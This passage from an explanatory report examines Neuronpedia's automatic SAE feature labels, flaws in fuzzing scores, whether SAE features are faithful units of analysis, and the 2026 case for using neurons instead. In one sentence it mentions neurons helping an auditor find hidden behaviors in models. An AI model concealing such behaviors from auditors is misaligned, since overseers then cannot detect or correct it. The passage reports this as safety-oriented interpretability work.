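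That result is far better than the one *SAEVerbalizer* reports for the same model, but the two are compatible. Karne's SAEs have one-sixteenth as many features, and the selection kept only features active in two languages. The labels omit the range of inputs on which a feature is reliable, so someone who audits a model with the "political leaders" feature cannot tell from the label that it is less reliable in Serbian.

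### Scoring without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen found that fuzzing, a test whose scores are meant to help researchers find bad labels, can be passed without the label.

In a made-up example with the structure of the site's GPT-2 runs, a feature has the label "farming and agriculture". The code cuts each active passage to 17 tokens centered on the peak activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, perhaps "tractor". It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, perhaps "tractor" and the word after it. An inactive passage, such as one about a tax ruling, gets four marks. The code resets its random number generator each time, so every inactive passage for this feature is marked in the same places, perhaps on tokens 2, 5, 12 and 16.

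The judge is supposed to recognize that "tractor" fits the label and that the words from the tax ruling do not. But a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets both passages right without using the label, so it would do equally well with any other.

If the rule accepts 19 of 20 active passages and rejects all five inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 1)/2, or 0.975. Across 1,001 stored runs on 500 random GPT-2 features, the rule averaged 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges.

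Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the scoring code. If the marks in inactive passages were instead at random positions, about one passage in five would have a mark on the ninth token. The rule's score would then fall to 0.880, and the rule would beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage.

A second rule uses only the number of marks, not their positions. It scores 0.969, because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. According to Neuronpedia's description of fuzzing, both kinds of passage have the same proportion of marked tokens, so the code apparently doesn't work as intended. In 27 newer runs on Gemma 2 2B features, passages of 127 tokens removed the position clue, and the equivalent of the ninth-token rule scored only 0.552. Counting marks still worked, scoring 0.981 against 0.794 for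 the judges.

The judges showed no sign of using the position clue. For each of three judges, Chen found 16 passages where the clue pointed to the wrong answer. The judges each accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages whose center was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive passages whose center was marked. The sample is small, and these results don't show whether the judges used the number of marks. Judges did somewhat better on features where counting marks worked better, but those features may have had clearer activation patterns.

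A score of 0.838 is therefore poor evidence that a label is good, because a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. It is not evidence that the label is bad either. To test whether the labels contain real information, Chen cut new passages at random offsets for 49 of the features, which removed the position clue. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then used each label to predict the activation on every token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The labels therefore contain some real information about these features, but not nearly enough to predict their activations well.

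Chen also checked whether the position clue changes how the labels rank. Jev's scores on the site's passages and on the new ones ranked the 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Comparing labels by score may therefore still be useful even though the scores are too high, but Chen tested this only with Jev's predictions, not with the stored fuzzing scores. Chen also cites a finding that SAEs trained on random networks get good label scores, a problem that changing the marks would not fix.

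### What Neuronpedia has changed

When Lin and Bloom relaunched the site in 2024, they described its automatic explanations as "not currently amazing" and hoped to improve them. Visitors could test a label by typing in new text. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) describes a more systematic test of a feature that seemed to be active on words starting with z. Lin ran all 427 such words from a Scrabble list through the site's API, and the feature was active on every one.

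That is good evidence that the feature has few gaps, though the test included no words that start with other letters. Live testing could also reveal the misses that Karne measured, but only if someone tested the feature on Serbian text.

In June 2025, Lin introduced the labeling method that produced the "say 8" label. The old method had described another transcoder feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new one, which also considers the output tokens a feature promotes, labeled it "cities", because those tokens are all names of cities. Some features with no apparent theme in their top texts may therefore have an obvious one in their outputs, which better labeling can identify. Lin acknowledged that the new method might miss subtle patterns spread over longer passages, but had not yet found a case.

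In November 2025, Neuronpedia refreshed its Gemma Scope labels using a later method, described in its *np_acts-logits-general*. This method gives the labeling model fewer instructions and relies more on the model's ability. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Neuronpedia relabeled three to five layers in each set of SAEs. Neither announcement compared the accuracy of the old and new labels on a common test.

The 2026 audits don't allow that comparison. The GPT-2 scoring runs date from February and March 2025, before both changes. Gemma Scope 2 was added to the site after both, so the labels in the other two audits probably come from the newer methods. The Neuronpedia page for a feature of Gemma 4, an even later model, lists the November method as the source of its label. If the labels that the *SAEVerbalizer* researchers inspected also came from that method, the improved labeling was wrong for about half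 of the inspected features that had a clear pattern.

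## Whether sparse autoencoder features are faithful units of analysis

A sparse autoencoder feature is a faithful unit of analysis only if it matches something the model uses in its computation. The autoencoder is not part of the model it describes, so its features may reflect the training text or the sparsity penalty more than the model. A label can describe a feature accurately even if the model doesn't use that feature.

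### An objection from 2024

In the 2024 post that relaunched Neuronpedia for SAE research, Lin and Bloom answered the question "what if SAEs suck?" by saying they were "cautiously optimistic". They hoped the site would help researchers find out quickly if SAEs did turn out to be bad, by letting them compare SAEs with other techniques and try to break them.

A commenter objected that SAEs might reveal structure in the data rather than the network. If two things often occur together in text, an SAE might give the pair a single feature even though the model handles them separately. The site's team pointed to an early Anthropic test, in which an SAE trained on a model with random weights found noticeably different features, many of them active on a single token such as "span" or "file". But they conceded that training also pushes a model to learn the structure of its data, so it was unclear what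 observation would distinguish the two cases, and they wrote that working this out seemed important.

### Features that split and combine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken into smaller parts. Bloom and Tigges co-wrote the paper, so people close to Neuronpedia were doing what the launch post had promised.

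"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested the completeness of SAEs by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. It used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Some of the added features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means they carried information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already had similar features, so the same information was counted twice. Between the two smallest SAEs, a feature tended to help if its cosine similarity to every existing feature was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

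Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but larger ones have a different problem, caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for blue and one for square. An SAE with a feature for each needs two activations of 1, so its penalty is proportional to 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them can produce the same vector with one activation of √2, or about 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, the penalty favors nine combined features over six separate ones if the SAE has enough features, even if color and shape are unrelated in the data.

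Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Parts found this way often resembled features in smaller SAEs.

This evidence is geometric, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks an Einstein unit. The model could have one whose direction lies close to those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. Still, an Einstein feature in one SAE is only weak evidence that the model represents Einstein as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any canonical list of features exists, and advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and use whichever suits the task.

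Larger SAEs also have more features that miss relevant text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, most of the tested features were usually active on the new passages. But of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half. Human raters judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so poorly written passages did not explain the misses. The test excluded 79% of this SAE's features, mostly because they were too rare or stopped activating on shortened text, so it may have favored simpler features.

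### What changes with the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights. If SAEs recover the model's own units, the choice of starting weights should make little difference.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in the first SAE with one in the second, maximizing the average similarity between pairs. They called a feature shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

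Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model and data, but with different random seeds, shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had good labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether a language model could use the label to pick out texts that activate the feature. Yet its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. An accurate label therefore does not mean that retraining the SAE would produce the same feature again.

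Stability also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with the basic design and sparsity penalty, like Bloom's, were more stable than newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

This makes failing to find a feature for a concept on Neuronpedia poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. It also complicates comparisons within Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so similarities between features in neighboring layers may partly result from the shared seed.

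Later work makes the instability look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most were active on rare surface patterns in the text.

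They also built an artificial case with known features, some of which occupied a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction. SAEs trained with different seeds found the same space but divided it into different features. This is possible because any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it. In such cases the faithful unit is a group of features, whereas Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page and label.

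### SAEs trained on random networks

If SAEs reveal structure in the data, they should find features that look meaningful even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's usual vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

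Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the kind of test Neuronpedia uses. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one.

One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since each word or concept appears in few places, and a random network passes on much of that structure. Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that this could happen but did not establish that it explains their results. They also note that an SAE could be describing a random network faithfully, because passing on structure is a simple computation.

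The features themselves did differ between random and trained networks. In random networks, they were mostly active on one token or a few specific ones, in both early and late layers. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. This agrees with the Anthropic test that Neuronpedia's team had cited in 2024, and suggests that some SAE features do reflect what the model learned. An earlier study of models trained on chess games, which Heap and colleagues discuss, also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The results therefore cast more doubt on label scores than on SAEs, because the average score can be high even when the network has learned nothing.

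Other interpretability methods share this weakness. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare it to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They point out that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, give plausible explanations of random networks, and they recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative. Interventions like the one that changed Gemma's answer from Austin to Sacramento are harder to dismiss this way, since a random network wouldn't give a correct answer for an intervention to change.

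### Usefulness without faithfulness

An unfaithful feature might still be useful for detecting a concept or steering a model. AxBench, the Stanford benchmark that Neuronpedia hosts, tested both uses in 2025, and simple baselines beat SAEs at each. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than adding a feature's direction. The difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept was a better detector of that concept than an SAE feature.

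Defenders of SAEs replied that AxBench had chosen the wrong features for steering. It picked features by their labels, but a feature that is active on a topic doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Choosing features by their effect on the output improves steering considerably. This is a good answer to part of the steering result, but it does not help with detection.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs in 2025. In one test, simple classifiers trained on a model's raw activations recognized harmful requests better than SAEs did. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025) that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress empirically.

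DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same month. The two decisions are compatible, because a team can think SAEs are worth sharing as tools without believing that they find a model's true units. The release therefore does not imply that DeepMind considers SAE features faithful.

SAEs are easiest to justify for exploration, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. An SAE can produce a list of candidate features without the labeled examples that a classifier needs or the named concept that a steering prompt needs. Tian and colleagues cite work that used SAEs to find surprising information in a model's activations and to explore training data. Missing or merged features matter less here, as long as the researcher tests each lead by other means.

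Differences between SAEs matter much more when someone wants to show that something is absent from a model. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that listing every feature in a model might let researchers verify that the model "will never lie". A list that changes with the SAE's seed and size cannot support that conclusion.

### The case for neurons

Using neurons also requires no labeled examples or prior hypothesis, and they are already part of the model. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), and each contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed vector. A circuit diagram that includes all the neurons therefore doesn't need the error nodes that make many attribution graphs hard to use.

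Researchers mostly gave up on neurons as units of analysis because so many seemed polysemantic. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Arora and Wu had also led the work on AxBench.

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. The essay reports that nothing in the model reads that combination back out. When Cammarata changed the model's architecture but not its size or training data, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.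 Smaller versions of the new model had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

For language models, the main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

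In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI, the source of Neuronpedia's first labeling method, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the change since then to better tools. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the older tool used only the preceding text, but in many of those cases the neuron was predicting that "boat" would come next. Neuronpedia's old method made the same kind of mistake, so some of the evidence against neurons may have reflected bad labels.

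Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic measurements. Tigges, the lead author, had earlier worked on both Neuronpedia's circuit tracer and the study by Leask and colleagues. The paper examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

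AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even an overly broad description would rule out most of it. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the test could have undone. These results do not show that neurons are easier to describe than SAE features, because most of Neuronpedia's feature labels come from methods that run no experiments.

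*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic Fellows, reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to the output. It used the Jacobian Lens to read each neuron's contribution and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle, but its automatic description did not mention the name. The lens is limited to single-token concepts, so it could miss other kinds of mixture.

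Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples but better than keyword search. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons now compete with SAEs even in exploration, and they need no extra training.

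The most detailed objection concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, nobody can read that many for every token. A circuit for one behavior may need far fewer, so these results can be compatible with the sparse circuits that Arora and colleagues found.

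The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2% figure left out an expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better way of choosing neurons would need to keep only 12%.

Another objection is about which texts researchers test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong user called testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that serves one function in ordinary text could serve another in a situation the tests did not include. The same concern applies to SAE features.

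The case for neurons, even if correct, applies to MLPs, while many SAEs on Neuronpedia describe the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream has a much greater need to compress information. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries. If Linsefors is right, SAEs or something like them may still be needed to read the residual stream, but neurons would be the better starting point for studying what an MLP computes.

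Neuronpedia now covers both approaches. On November 9, 2026, the day before Goodfire published its companion paper, the site announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. The inneratom-ai group plans its own labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.
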